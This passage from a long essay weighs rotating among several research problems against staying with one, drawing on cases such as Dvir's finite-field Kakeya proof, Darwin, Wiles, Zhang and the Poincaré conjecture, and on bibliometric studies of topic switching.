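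A musician who replied to Rocca deals with this by making himself wait until the next evening's session to listen to what he recorded. He finds that the less he remembers, the more easily he hears what else the piece could become. A mathematician can't go that far, because she has to know what she has proved, but she could keep her results and her failed attempts in separate places. On returning, she would read the results, spend a day or two on whatever occurs to her, and only then look at the failures to see whether she has repeated one. She might waste that time, but this is a small loss if she has been away for months and would otherwise begin where she got stuck.

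Regular rereading, which Schulman does with his research notebook every week or two, can also keep a shelved problem from fading so far that it takes days to recover. This has some indirect support from memory experiments, in which people remember material longer when they study it in separate sessions than all at once. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan based their study on this finding. Rereading notes on four shelved problems for half an hour each would take two hours a month. To avoid rehearsing the old approach each month, she could reread only the results and open questions, and try to recall why each question was hard before checking the answer.

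## Whether work on one problem helps with another

Working on a second hard problem may be a poor way to rest from the first, but it can supply something the first problem needs, such as a method or a result. This is called transfer.

Sometimes both problems call for the same technique. Farnam Street's *Why Cross-Pollinating Your Work, Works* retells an example from Tim Harford's *Messy*. In the 1920s Dick Drew, who sold sandpaper for the company now called 3M, was thinking about how to paint a car and realised that the job needed a roll of sandpaper without the sand, which led to masking tape. Sometimes the problems are only analogous, and the researcher borrows a way of looking at the problem but has to work out each step afresh. Work on one problem may also leave a by-product, such as a lemma, a program or a counterexample, that another problem turns out to need.

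Work on one problem probably helps most with another when the two are neither very close nor very far apart, because what the researcher learns has to be both new to her and useful for the other problem. The following example uses invented numbers and treats newness and usefulness as independent. If a researcher could use 90 per cent of what a neighbouring problem requires her to know, but already knows 90 per cent of it, only 9 per cent is both useful and new. For a problem at a middle distance, she might be able to use 40 per cent and find 60 per cent new, which makes 24 per cent. For a remote problem, 5 per cent might be useful and 95 per cent new, which makes just under 5 per cent.

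### How a problem about lines met a problem about randomness

The finite-field Kakeya problem is a well-documented case from mathematics. The original Kakeya problem is to find how small a set in ordinary space can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. In the 1990s Thomas Wolff proposed a simpler version that replaces the number line with a finite field, a system of *q* numbers in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. With *q* = 5, the numbers are 0 to 4, and counting starts again at 0 after 4. The plane then has 25 points, and each line has five. In this version a Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and Wolff asked whether it must fill at least some fixed fraction of the space, however large *q* is.

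For about a decade, specialists got partial answers, mostly by counting how lines can cross. In 2008 Zeev Dvir, then a doctoral student in computer science, solved the problem in a few pages.

He had been working on *mergers*. A merger takes several strings of bits, at least one of which is truly random, though nobody knows which, and combines them into one nearly random string. A natural way to do this is to treat the strings as points in a space over a finite field and pick a random point on the line through them. The merger would fail if its output kept landing in some small set, which would then have to contain large parts of many lines. Computer scientists had therefore arrived at nearly the same question as Wolff through their work on mergers.

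Dvir's proof uses polynomials. In the plane with *q* = 5, it shows that a Kakeya set has at least 15 of the 25 points:

1. Suppose a Kakeya set had only 14 points. A polynomial in *x* and *y* of degree at most 4 has 15 coefficients. Making it zero at 14 points gives 14 linear equations in 15 unknowns, so there is a polynomial *P*, not identically zero, that is zero on the whole set.
2. Along any line in the set, *P* becomes a polynomial in one variable. Its degree is at most 4, yet it is zero at all five points of the line. A polynomial of degree 4 can have at most four zeros unless all its coefficients are zero, so they must all be zero here.
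3. The leading coefficient along a line depends only on the line's direction. It is found by putting the direction into the highest-degree part of *P*. Since the set has a line in every direction, this part of *P* is zero everywhere in the plane.
4. A polynomial of degree less than 5 can't be zero at all 25 points unless it is identically zero, so the highest-degree part of *P* would have to vanish, which contradicts its being the highest-degree part.

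The same argument in *n* dimensions shows that a Kakeya set has at least *q*ⁿ/*n*! points, which is half the plane or a sixth of three-dimensional space. (Dvir's first version gave a slightly weaker bound, and Noga Alon and Terence Tao saw how to improve it.)

The main idea is to fit a low-degree polynomial through some points and then look at it along a line. Specialists in error-correcting codes already used it to recover damaged data. Someone with Dvir's training could try it on Wolff's problem without learning anything new, whereas people who had spent years on the geometry of lines had less reason to think of it. The work on Wolff's problem then helped with mergers, when Dvir and Avi Wigderson extended the argument to build better ones. Larry Guth and Nets Katz developed polynomial methods further and in 2010 nearly settled Paul Erdős's 1946 question about how many different distances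 there must be between a given number of points in the plane.

These problems come from distant fields, one from the study of waves and integrals and the other from the theory of computing, but solving them required similar methods. The original Kakeya problem in ordinary space looks much more like Wolff's, but Dvir's proof did not solve it, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl relied largely on other methods when they proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. A researcher who hopes that work on one problem will help with another should therefore compare the methods each requires, although these are harder to identify than the problem's subject.

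This case doesn't show how often methods transfer between problems. Researchers rarely write up failed attempts to use a method from one problem on another, and there must be many of these for every success like the Kakeya proof. Dvir also knew the polynomial technique thoroughly before he used it, so his proof gives little support to the hope that two weeks in an unfamiliar field will supply the missing idea.

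### Darwin's worms

The psychologist Howard Gruber's account of Charles Darwin is the best-known argument that great scientists gain from overlapping projects. Darwin alternated between geology, zoology, botany and psychology throughout his life, focusing on some projects while others waited. He also studied earthworms for more than forty years, and turned to them when he was anxious or puzzled. Gruber called such a set of projects a *network of enterprise*.

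According to Farnam Street, Gruber and his colleague Sara Davis claim four benefits for working on several projects at once. Knowledge from one project can make progress possible in another. A change of subject makes people more attentive, much as tourists notice things that locals ignore. People may go on working unconsciously on a problem they have left. And when they get stuck on one project, they can escape to another. Only the first of these benefits is transfer. Darwin's work on worms seems to have served mainly as an escape, like Conway's workable problem, but it may also have involved transfer. Darwin explained coral reefs, the slow burial of stones by worms and the origin of species in the same way, by small changes that add up over a very long time. He may have carried this analogy from one project to the next, or it may have been a habit of mind that would have shown up in anything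 he studied.

Darwin also had a private income, no teaching duties and several decades to work in, so he could spend forty years on a project. His career and Wiles's six years on one theorem show that great work is possible with either overlapping projects or a single focus. Farnam Street itself warns that running many projects in parallel can be stressful and lead to little progress. To avoid this, Harford keeps more than fifteen projects on cards on his office wall but lets himself work on only three of them, so the rest form a dormant list of the kind Feynman recommended.

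### The 43 changes of topic

Successful scientists are often said to have changed topic 43 times over their first hundred papers. The figure goes back to a 1993 paper by Robert Root-Bernstein, Maurine Bernstein and Helen Garnier, and Harford's *Messy* made it widely known. It is an average for only some of the 40 scientists whom the psychologist Bernice Eiduson began to interview in 1958, those who went on to have long careers with a high impact.

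The number is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts changes of topic, and a scientist can make 43 changes by alternating between two topics. A hundred papers allow 99 changes, so the topic stayed the same from one paper to the next 56 times. How impressive the number is depends on how different two papers must be to count as separate topics and on how often less successful scientists changed topic, both of which people who quote it usually leave out.

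### Counting switches in thousands of careers

Larger studies use publication records and a fixed rule for what counts as a topic. In *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017) identified topics by the subject codes that physics journals attach to papers. They studied 14,715 physicists who had published at least 16 papers in American Physical Society journals between 1976 and 2009, and compared the mix of subjects in each person's first eight papers with the mix in their last eight. Most had changed little, and the number of physicists fell exponentially as the size of the change increased.

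When physicists took up a new subject, it was usually close to what they already did. To check this, Jia and colleagues replaced the subjects in each record with randomly chosen ones, and most careers then showed a large change. They also found that physicists were more likely to return to a subject they had studied recently than to one from long ago, and tended not to go back to their original subjects.

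Zeng and colleagues found signs of rotation in the same journals, though the previous finding seems to count against it. The physicists they studied typically had only three or four sizeable topics, and for half of them the three largest covered more than 70 per cent of their papers. Physicists who started their careers later had no more topics than their predecessors but switched between them more often. Earlier generations tended to stay with a topic for a long time before leaving it, while later ones worked on several almost simultaneously. To reproduce these patterns in a simulation, they had to let each new paper start from a randomly chosen earlier one about 60 per cent of the time, rather than always from the latest.

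The two findings are compatible if physicists alternate among a few current topics and gradually drop the oldest ones. This is weak evidence that someone who rotates is unlikely to return to a problem left alone for years, although physicists may well have dropped some old topics because they had solved them.

The studies also measure different things, as three invented careers of six papers each show. Each letter stands for a topic unrelated to the others. The last column applies Jia and colleagues' scale to the first three papers and the last three.

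| Order of papers | Topics | Switches | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A B B B | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A B A B A B | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| A B C D E F | 6 | 5 | 1.0 |

Only the researcher in the second row returns to her problems. If we count switches, she looks just like the researcher in the third row, who never does, and if we measure overall change, she looks like someone who has hardly changed what she works on. Neither measure identifies rotation, so a finding that "switching" helps or harms may be about people who don't rotate.

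### What happens to citations when researchers move

In 2025 Ryan Hill and colleagues reported that, across millions of papers and patents, the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. They called this the "pivot penalty". *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), which reviews such studies, explains that they measure this distance by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the author's earlier papers cited. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, so it is less likely that the penalty arises only because people move when their work is going badly. The finding fits the view that expertise is hard to replace, but someone who suddenly switches to studying a virus is in a different position from someone who moves to a second problem she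 chose months ago and already knows.

de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, followed 29,197 biomedical researchers and divided their careers into three-year periods. The National Library of Medicine tags every paper in its database with standard subject headings, so they could measure how strongly a researcher concentrated on certain headings compared with everyone else publishing at the time. They then compared each researcher with herself in other periods. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation went with about 25 per cent more citations per paper. Early in a career, the figure could be as high as 75 per cent, and it was larger for people who published little.

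A specialist in this study can work on several problems. de Rassenfosse and colleagues give the example of a researcher who publishes almost entirely on the overlap between Alzheimer's disease, electrophysiology and drug discovery. She counts as highly specialised because the same few subject headings keep appearing on her papers. She would count as just as specialised if she rotated monthly among four open problems in that area. A colleague who covered the same three subjects mostly in separate papers would count as more of a generalist. The study is therefore evidence about how closely related a researcher's problems should be, and has little bearing on how many she should have.

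The same study also found that researchers who made larger changes in their subjects from one three-year period to the next got more citations. A fall of 0.1 in the similarity between two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with about 4 per cent more citations. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think that abrupt changes do harm in the short term, while never changing weakens the benefits of specialisation over longer periods. *Become a better you* had similar findings. It compared the citations to scientists' earlier and later papers, according to Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*.

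The review in *Specialisation and experience of research teams* also reports that the researchers with the largest impact worked on diverse topics over their careers but specialised in one or two fields at any given time. For rotation, that would mean choosing current problems from the same area and letting that area change over the years.

There are two reasons to be careful with the biomedical figures. First, citations partly measure how well known someone is, and a young researcher who publishes everything in one small community will become known there sooner. Zeng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why physicists who switch often are cited less, which is that they may be less likely to be seen as leaders in any one area. Neither kind of recognition would help anyone solve a problem. Second, every researcher in the main biomedical sample had published at least 100 papers. The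 results were almost identical for people with 75 to 99 papers, but a mathematician may publish far fewer than that in a lifetime. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that the rewards may be quite different in fields with small teams and low publishing rates, such as mathematics.

Topic switching looks better by another measure of success. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) summarises a study by Yang of 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020. Yang measured whether papers were disruptive, which roughly means that later papers cite them without also citing the work they built on. An increase of one standard deviation in topic switching made papers 39 per cent more likely to be disruptive. If both this and the biomedical result hold, researchers who switch more may be cited less on average but open new directions more often. Someone working on a famous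 open problem might accept fewer citations for a better chance of opening a new direction. However, the measure is crude, because a paper can also count as disruptive when later papers fail to cite its predecessors.

Yang also found that switching has declined over time, but Zeng and colleagues found that it increased. Both may be right, because they used very different samples and measures.

### Exploring first, then settling

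If a narrow focus helps at some times and a change of direction helps at others, the order may matter. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied hot streaks, or bursts of high-impact work, in the careers of 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors. They measured how evenly each person's work was spread over topics, from 0 for a single topic to 1 for a new topic every time. Scientists' work was more varied just before a hot streak, and more concentrated during it, than in copies of their careers in which the hot streak began at a random point.

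A period of exploration followed by a period of focus raised a scientist's chance of starting a hot streak by 19.2 per cent over the baseline. This is a relative increase, so a baseline chance of 10 per cent would rise to about 12. Scientists who focused without exploring first had a lower chance than the baseline, as did those who explored without focusing afterwards.

Liu and colleagues propose that exploration turns up good ideas and focus lets a scientist develop them. This fits the lesson of the Roman court cases, which is to work on several problems only until one of them becomes tractable. But some of the focus could result from success. A scientist who has just made an important discovery will probably write several more papers about it, whatever she was doing before.

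The topic that scientists settled on was less likely than the others to be the most recently explored, the most cited or the most popular. In many cases, then, they must have returned to a topic they had left for a while. Among the publication studies, this is about the closest evidence of the return that rotation depends on, though returning to a topic is much less specific than returning to a problem.

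Staying with the same line of work can become a disadvantage when the whole field changes. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in the decade before 2013. Deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) then displaced many of the statistical methods these researchers were expert in. Bao, Lu and Li scored each year's papers from 0 to 100 for similarity to the author's earlier ones. Before 2013, similarity made hardly any difference to a paper's citation rank among papers at the same conference. After 2013, papers with ten more points of similarity ranked about two percentile points lower.

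The researchers who stayed closer to their old work also published more, by about 0.3 papers a year for every ten points, but each paper mattered slightly less. Researchers who had been successful before 2013 were slower to adapt.

Persistence, as Bao and colleagues use the term, covers methods as well as problems. If a researcher spent ten years on one problem and then tried deep learning on it, her new papers would be less similar to her earlier ones, and she would count as having moved away. This matters to someone deciding how long to stay with a problem, because the study is consistent with the view that a researcher should keep her problem and transfer a method to it from elsewhere.

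### Who switches, and who gets the credit

Researchers also differ in whether they want to switch problems, which complicates every comparison between those who do and those who don't. Thomas Bateman and Andrew Hess described two hypothetical studies to medical researchers, one deep and specialised and the other broader. Both were fully funded and relevant to the participants' expertise. As Bateman recounts in R&D World's *Scientists tend to Superspecialize, but there are Ways They Can Change* (2015), two-thirds said they would choose the deeper study. They saw the broader one as riskier and less important.

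In a second study, Bateman and Hess compared questionnaires from 466 medical researchers with their publications over ten years. Those keen to demonstrate high performance had published more deeply but not more broadly, while the reverse was true of those who wanted to learn new things even if it hurt their careers somewhat. If competitive people specialise, they may also do other things that attract citations, such as promoting their work, and a simple comparison would attribute the whole effect to specialisation. The biomedical study partly avoids this problem by comparing people with themselves, which controls for anything about a person that stays the same, but not for changes such as a large grant that pays for both a new direction and better equipment.

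Money and colleagues matter especially for transfer between problems. *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports the pattern stated in its title. A well-connected scientist who takes up a new topic can work with someone who already knows it, and so avoids much of the effort of getting started. From her publication record, she appears to have carried an idea from one subject to another, but the idea may have passed between two people who each stayed in their own subject. A student who switched topics as she did, but without her collaborators, would probably do worse.

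The records also can't show when anyone was stuck, or whether they were rotating between problems. Suppose one mathematician alternates weekly between two problems for two years, and another spends a year on each. If they publish the same two papers in the same months, their records are identical.

### How far away the second problem should be

Still, most of these studies support working on closely related problems. Physicists mostly move to nearby topics, moves to distant topics reduce citations in the short run, and biomedical researchers do well when their current work is close together. These findings don't show that ideas carry over between neighbouring problems, because they could all result from the effort of learning a new field. But a researcher who switches problems at an impasse has to make that effort too, so the evidence favours a second problem close enough to the first that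 she can start work on it within days.

The second problem can also be too similar to the first. If both need the same missing idea, a researcher will get stuck on both at once, as in the idle-time model, and if she is fixated on one approach, she will probably bring it to the second problem too. A better second problem would have much in common with the first except for the obstacle. For example, if she is stuck because she can't bound an error term, another problem with the same error term is a bad choice, but working on one where someone has already bounded a similar term by a method unfamiliar to her would teach her that method.

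Wolff's finite-field problem was a companion of this kind. It kept the original's central question but removed many of the technical difficulties, so people could try ideas on it with little effort. A drawback of simplifying a problem is that the idea that solves the simpler version may rely on the simplification. Dvir's proof needs a line to have only finitely many points, but more of them than the degree of the polynomial, and an ordinary line segment has infinitely many. Anyone who worked on the finite-field version only to solve the original would have been disappointed in that respect, although they would have learned a method that solved other problems.

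Distant problems are harder to justify as part of a rotation, though they can still be worth reading about. Most won't help with a researcher's main problem, and it takes weeks to get to know one well enough to find out. An hour-long seminar in another department can be enough for her to learn that people there have a standard way of dealing with something that looks like her obstacle. If it looks promising, she can then spend weeks studying it or find a collaborator who already knows it.

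## The case for staying with one problem

An hour in another department's seminar hardly affects a researcher's work on her main problem, but defenders of single focus think a month on a second problem can remove any chance of solving the main one if it is among the hardest. They argue that nobody can solve such a problem without holding many facts, examples and failed attempts in mind at once. Building up this knowledge takes months, so the chance of success stays close to zero for a long time before it rises. During those months, a researcher with another problem waiting can easily leave shortly before she would have made progress. If she does this every time, she may never understand a hard problem well enough to solve it.

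A research problem can involve a great deal of context. In the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat*, Wiles said that another mathematician would need two or three months of close study just to follow an explanation of one error in his work.

Whether she would *never* get deep enough depends on how much she forgets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gains one unit of context for each week of work and needs 12 units to have a real chance. Without interruptions, she gets there in 12 weeks. If she instead works four weeks on and four weeks off, and forgets half of what she has built up during each absence, she ends her first stay with 4 units, her second with 6 and her third with 7. The total approaches 8, so she never reaches 12. In general, the limit is *w*/(1 − *r*), where *w* is the length of a stay in weeks and *r* is the share she still remembers when she returns.

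If her notes preserve three quarters, the ceiling rises to 16, and she reaches 12 units during her fifth stay, after about 36 weeks. If she forgets half but stays eight weeks at a time, with four weeks away, she reaches 12 units in week 20. So the argument is strong against short, equal turns, but much weaker against having one main problem and taking occasional breaks from it.

Tao usually has several things to work on, but in *On Time Management* he says he can work on only one single-authored paper at a time. He says he can work on many joint papers in parallel because he is often waiting for a co-author.

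### Eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Wiles fell in love with it at ten but put it aside when he became a mathematician, because the only known techniques were 130 years old and he could have spent years getting nowhere. He later called working on it at that stage "irresponsible", according to Math with Bad Drawings' *Three Rules for Tackling a World Famous Math Problem* (2017). Instead, he used Iwasawa theory to study elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations.

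Andrew Wiles recalls in the NOVA documentary *The Proof* (1997) that he dropped all his other research after a friend told him, in the summer of 1986, that Ken Ribet had linked Fermat's Last Theorem to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. The conjecture says that every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great many symmetries. Gerhard Frey had shown how to turn a solution of Fermat's equation into a strange elliptic curve, and Ribet proved that such a curve would violate the conjecture. Anyone who proved enough of the conjecture to rule out Frey's curve would therefore also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

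While Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, he went on lecturing at Princeton but stopped going to conferences, according to the mathematics magazine Plus, and many people concluded that he had run out of ideas. To hide what he was doing, he published, a little at a time, research he had saved up. This made him seem to be working on other things, so a study of publication records would probably have missed the best-known case of single focus in modern mathematics.

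Wiles spent the first two years looking for a strategy. After three years, he had found a way to compare elliptic curves with modular forms by first converting the curves into objects called Galois representations. To finish the comparison he needed a certain formula, and he struggled for months to get it from Iwasawa theory. Then, at a conference in the summer of 1991, his former supervisor John Coates told him about a paper by Matthias Flach, who had taken a first step towards that formula. Wiles put the Iwasawa approach aside and worked day and night to extend Flach's method.

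In January 1993 Andrew Wiles told a colleague, Nick Katz, that he was working on Fermat's Last Theorem. In May he read a sentence in a paper by Barry Mazur that gave him a way to handle the last few families of curves, and in June he announced the proof in Cambridge. People usually say he worked on it for six years, which is roughly how long he worked before telling Katz. He had spent seven years on it by the announcement and eight by the time he repaired the proof.

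Wiles compares research to exploring a dark mansion, where he stumbles around each room for about six months before he finds the light switch. He thought about the problem from waking until he fell asleep, and could relax only with his children. When he was stuck, he walked by a lake. In a later talk that Newport describes, he said that mathematicians have to accept being stuck, and that they learn everything they can about the problem, run out of ideas, stop and let the mind relax, then start again. So his single focus included breaks, but he didn't spend them on a second hard problem.

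While checking the manuscript that summer, Katz emailed Wiles questions almost every day. Wiles couldn't answer one of them, and by the end of September he knew that his extension of Flach's method had a serious gap. His attempts to repair it that autumn failed, as did three more months of attempts in early 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, he went back to work out exactly why the method failed, mainly to set his mind at rest. On the 19th he saw that the obstacle was just what he needed to make the Iwasawa approach work, three years after he had abandoned it. The corrected proof appeared in 1995.

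The way Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is good evidence for immersion. He combined two failed attempts, and only someone who knew both in great detail could have seen that they fitted together. But if he had cut himself off completely, he might not have heard of Flach's paper when he did. His whole career also looks like an example of shelving a problem and returning at the right time, since he left Fermat's problem for years, became an expert on elliptic curves, and came back when Ribet's result gave him a new way to approach it.

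### Zhang and the experts who gave up

Yitang Zhang was 55 and had published one research paper when he took up the problem of bounded gaps between primes in 2010. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, so the average gap between neighbouring primes grows without limit. Zhang wanted to show that infinitely many pairs are still closer together than some fixed distance. He taught calculus at the University of New Hampshire and was in his office seven days a week. Wilkinson's *New Yorker* profile, *The Pursuit of Beauty* (2015), reports that he worked on the problem for about two years without seeing any hope.

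On 3 July 2012, while staying with a friend in Colorado, he saw how to do it after walking around the back yard for half an hour. He had planned a break from work and brought no notes. In April 2013 he sent his proof, for a distance of 70 million, to *Annals of Mathematics*. The journal accepted it within three weeks, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang’s Spectacular Mathematical Journey*.

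Zhang combined two existing bodies of work. In 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had come close to a fixed bound. Earlier, Enrico Bombieri, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec had proved results on how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, but only under conditions that seemed to prevent anyone from combining these results with the 2005 work. Zhang understood their methods well enough to relax the conditions. Iwaniec told Wilkinson that he and others had also tried, but "didn't try long" because after failing they began to think there was some natural barrier.

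That remark is more useful than most success stories because it comes from experts who stopped. They seem to have concluded too much from a few failures, an error Steinhardt also warns about. Iwaniec didn't say that a more attractive problem drew him away, though having other work probably made it easier to accept that there was a barrier. He considers Zhang "willing to be stuck much longer" than others.

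Zhang is a less clear example of single focus. In 2007 he posted a flawed paper on another famous problem, the Landau–Siegel zeros conjecture, and after his success colleagues said he was working on it again. He may be better described as rotating very slowly between two major problems. His breakthrough also came during a holiday, and believers in incubation often cite events like that as evidence.

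### The Poincaré conjecture and others that did not yield

Christos Papakyriakopoulos had much better credentials than Zhang for spending years on a famous problem. In 1957 he proved Dehn's lemma, a result about three-dimensional spaces that topologists had wanted for decades, and he won a major prize for this and related work. At Princeton he had enough support not to worry about money. From the early 1960s until his death in 1976, he worked mostly on the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge is equivalent to a sphere if every loop in it shrinks to a point. He never proved it, and Bernard Maskit found counterexamples to his arguments three times.

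Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers he began to release in 2002. He used Ricci flow, a technique that Richard Hamilton proposed for the problem only in the 1980s, according to Live Science's *Science history*. Columbia Magazine reports that Perelman wrote to Hamilton in 1996 to suggest they collaborate, got no reply, and carried on alone. Papakyriakopoulos died before the technique was available. While working on Fermat, Wiles had worried that the methods he needed might not appear for a hundred years and that he could be "living in the wrong century".

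Wolfgang Haken also failed to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but he solved two other problems. He learned of all three in a 1947 lecture course. The other two were how to recognise an unknotted loop and whether four colours are enough for any map. Callahan, Kapovich and colleagues recount in *Wolfgang Haken, 1928–2022* that he worked on the three problems and their consequences for the rest of his career. He solved the unknotting problem while employed as an electrical engineer at Siemens, and the four-colour problem with Kenneth Appel in 1976. His "huge efforts" on the Poincaré conjecture produced no proof, so if he had worked only on that, he would have solved none of the three.

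A researcher may also be trying to prove something false. Zhang's doctoral thesis was on a weak form of the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that one mathematician described to Wilkinson as a "disaster problem" because of the trouble it had caused. In 2026 a counterexample found with the help of AI showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, as Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. No amount of immersion could have produced a general proof. Wiles says that mathematicians have to really believe a statement to prove it, and that they find it hard to look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. The belief that keeps a researcher working for years may therefore make it harder to notice that the statement is false.

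### Who gets a biography

Papakyriakopoulos is easy to find because he had already done something famous, but most people who fail at a famous problem leave little trace. *The Poincaré Conjecture 99 Years Later*, John Milnor's progress report, has a footnote listing nine mathematicians under "a representative collection of attacks", but it doesn't include how long any of them worked on the conjecture. The archives of *Annals* hold unpublished papers with claimed solutions to practically every known problem, some by people who, a mathematician told Wilkinson, had gone insane.

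Biographies of successful people can't settle whether single focus works, because they don't show how many others tried each approach. Suppose a reader knows of four people who solved famous problems, three by single focus and one by rotating. If 100 people tried single focus and 2,000 rotated, 3 per cent of the first group succeeded and 0.05 per cent of the second. If only 33 people rotated, about 3 per cent of each group succeeded. The four biographies would be the same in both cases, and so would the number of people, 97, who spent years on one problem without solving it.

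The 60-fold advantage in the example overstates the benefit of single focus, because part of it comes from extra hours. Someone who works only on one problem spends about ten times as many hours on it as someone who gives it a tenth of her time, and so should be about ten times as likely to solve it even if each hour is no more productive. Each hour of single focus would therefore be about six times as productive. The person who rotates may also solve other problems in the remaining nine tenths of her time.

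Many of those who succeeded also had jobs that didn't depend on solving their problem. Wiles was a professor at Princeton with finished papers in reserve, and Haken had tenure from 1965. Zhang had neither tenure nor papers in reserve, but his teaching job didn't require publications and left him time to think if he lived modestly. His earlier life is closer to what an unlucky researcher should expect. After finishing his doctorate in 1991 without publishing anything, he couldn't get an academic job for eight years, and for part of that time he kept the books for a sandwich shop.

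### Tao's warning

In *On requests for career advice*, an older version of his UCLA advice page, Tao warns mathematicians against becoming obsessed too early with a single big problem or theory. He grants that such obsession has solved several major problems, but says it has worked out well only for people who had both a secure career and a record of reliably producing significant papers in the area. He advises everyone else to tinker with the big problem occasionally and spend most of their time on more feasible ones, which build up their skill and credibility. He considers it a strong warning sign when someone stops writing up lesser results in the hope that one great success will make up for them.

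Tao's conditions don't predict success reliably, since Zhang succeeded without meeting either of them and Papakyriakopoulos failed despite largely meeting both. They are more useful for limiting the harm from failure, which is a good reason for a young researcher to take them seriously. Tao also writes that a mathematician working alone can solve a major problem, but only after talking to others and learning their techniques. This was true of Wiles and, to some extent, of Zhang, who learned the techniques from journals in the library.

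In *Principles of Effective Research*, the physicist Nielsen says that attacking only problems that are both difficult and important is a similar trap, and he thinks people can fall into it at any stage of a career. Conway's objection, that someone who gives a big problem all her time will probably end up depressed, also applies to people with tenure. Wiles, though, said he loved every minute of the first seven years and was unhappy only when he had to repair the proof in public. Zhang said he often felt peaceful. But people who can't bear being stuck for years give up early, so those who finish, like Wiles and Zhang, are bound to be unusually good at bearing it.

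### Rotating within one problem

A researcher who stays with one problem can still change her approach, moving between special cases, simplified versions and rival methods, as Wiles did with Iwasawa theory and Flach's method. She keeps using most of what she has learned, so returning to an earlier approach should take less time than returning to a different problem.

Millicosm's *How To Choose A Subproblem*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains how to stay with a long problem. It advises junior researchers who are excellent at problems that take a few hours but struggle with one that takes 400. It suggests they cut a 20-hour problem off the 400-hour one, and then cut one-hour problems off that.

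The essay's example is extending an algorithm called cumulant propagation to transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Cumulants are numbers that describe how quantities vary, beginning with the mean, the variance and the covariance (how two quantities vary together). The algorithm follows these numbers through a network. A researcher could simplify the question by following only the means, or she could try a simpler network. She could also collect facts, for instance by plotting how the cumulants grow with the size of the network. The algorithm assumes a limit on that growth, and the writer thinks she could check in ten minutes whether transformers stay within it. If they don't, she needs to rethink the plan.

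A small calculation shows how the means-only version could help with the whole problem. Let *x* and *y* each be 0 half the time and 2 half the time, so that both have a mean of 1. Someone who tracks only the means will predict that their product also averages 1, but it averages 2 if *x* and *y* are always equal, and 0 if one is always 2 when the other is 0. The researcher learns that wherever the network multiplies two varying quantities, means are not enough and she needs at least the covariance. Transformers multiply such quantities in their attention mechanism, which combines information from different parts of a text. The writer expects that the method is by far most likely to fail on attention, and so would try it there before the easier parts.

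But the writer also thinks Steinhardt and other advisers overrate the value of failing early. Under Steinhardt's formula, an approach fails if any part of it fails, but researchers can often fix that part, and what they learned along the way may still be useful. For example, Wiles's extension of Flach's method failed at a crucial step, and he needed what he had learned from it to repair the proof.

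Rotating within one problem doesn't protect a researcher if the whole problem is out of reach. A missing tool can block every special case at once, as it may have done for Papakyriakopoulos. A researcher may also keep producing small results without noticing that they no longer bring her closer to the main result. The writer therefore recommends keeping a map of how each piece fits into the larger problem.

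The essay's advice on quitting conflicts with Schulman's warning about switching too often. The writer argues that giving up too late can waste years, whereas giving up too early loses some scientific knowledge. The writer nearly stayed too long with a problem in graduate school, and stopped only after a chance conversation with a postdoctoral researcher. When somebody else solved the problem about four years later, the writer saw from the solution that they had been on the wrong track. Schulman's warning is based on projects abandoned during a long slog, and the essay's is based on a project that was going nowhere, so the two probably apply to different people.

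### When to choose single focus

The most encouraging sign for staying with one problem is a recent advance that has changed what is possible. Wiles started when Ribet published his link, Zhang started five years after Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım's result, and Perelman could use Ricci flow. In each case most experts still thought the problem was out of reach, so the researcher needs her own reason to think the advance is enough. It helps if she already knows the area well, as Wiles knew elliptic curves. Without a new tool or idea, she would be repeating what others have tried, and would do better to follow Tao's advice to build skill on related problems and come back in a couple of years.

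Staying with one problem also makes more sense when the context takes a long time to rebuild and the researcher can't preserve it in notes. The Roman court results suggest that it makes more sense, too, once she has a strategy and only has to carry it out.

Wiles recommends choosing a problem with "some structure", so that a mathematician who doesn't solve it will still prove other things. He would avoid a question such as whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers like 6 that equal the sum of their smaller divisors), because people have found too little structure in it after two thousand years. The mathematician also needs an income that doesn't depend on results for as long as she plans to work on the problem. Four years of doctoral funding is too short for a problem like Fermat's Last Theorem, though it may be enough for a special case of one.

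## How alignment researchers divide their time

Alignment researchers have written plenty of advice on choosing and dropping projects, but almost all of it is based on what they did themselves and what they think helped. Nobody seems to have compared researchers who rotate between problems with those who stay on one. The advice depends a good deal on whether the researcher giving it runs experiments on existing models or works on theory.

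### Experiments that finish overnight

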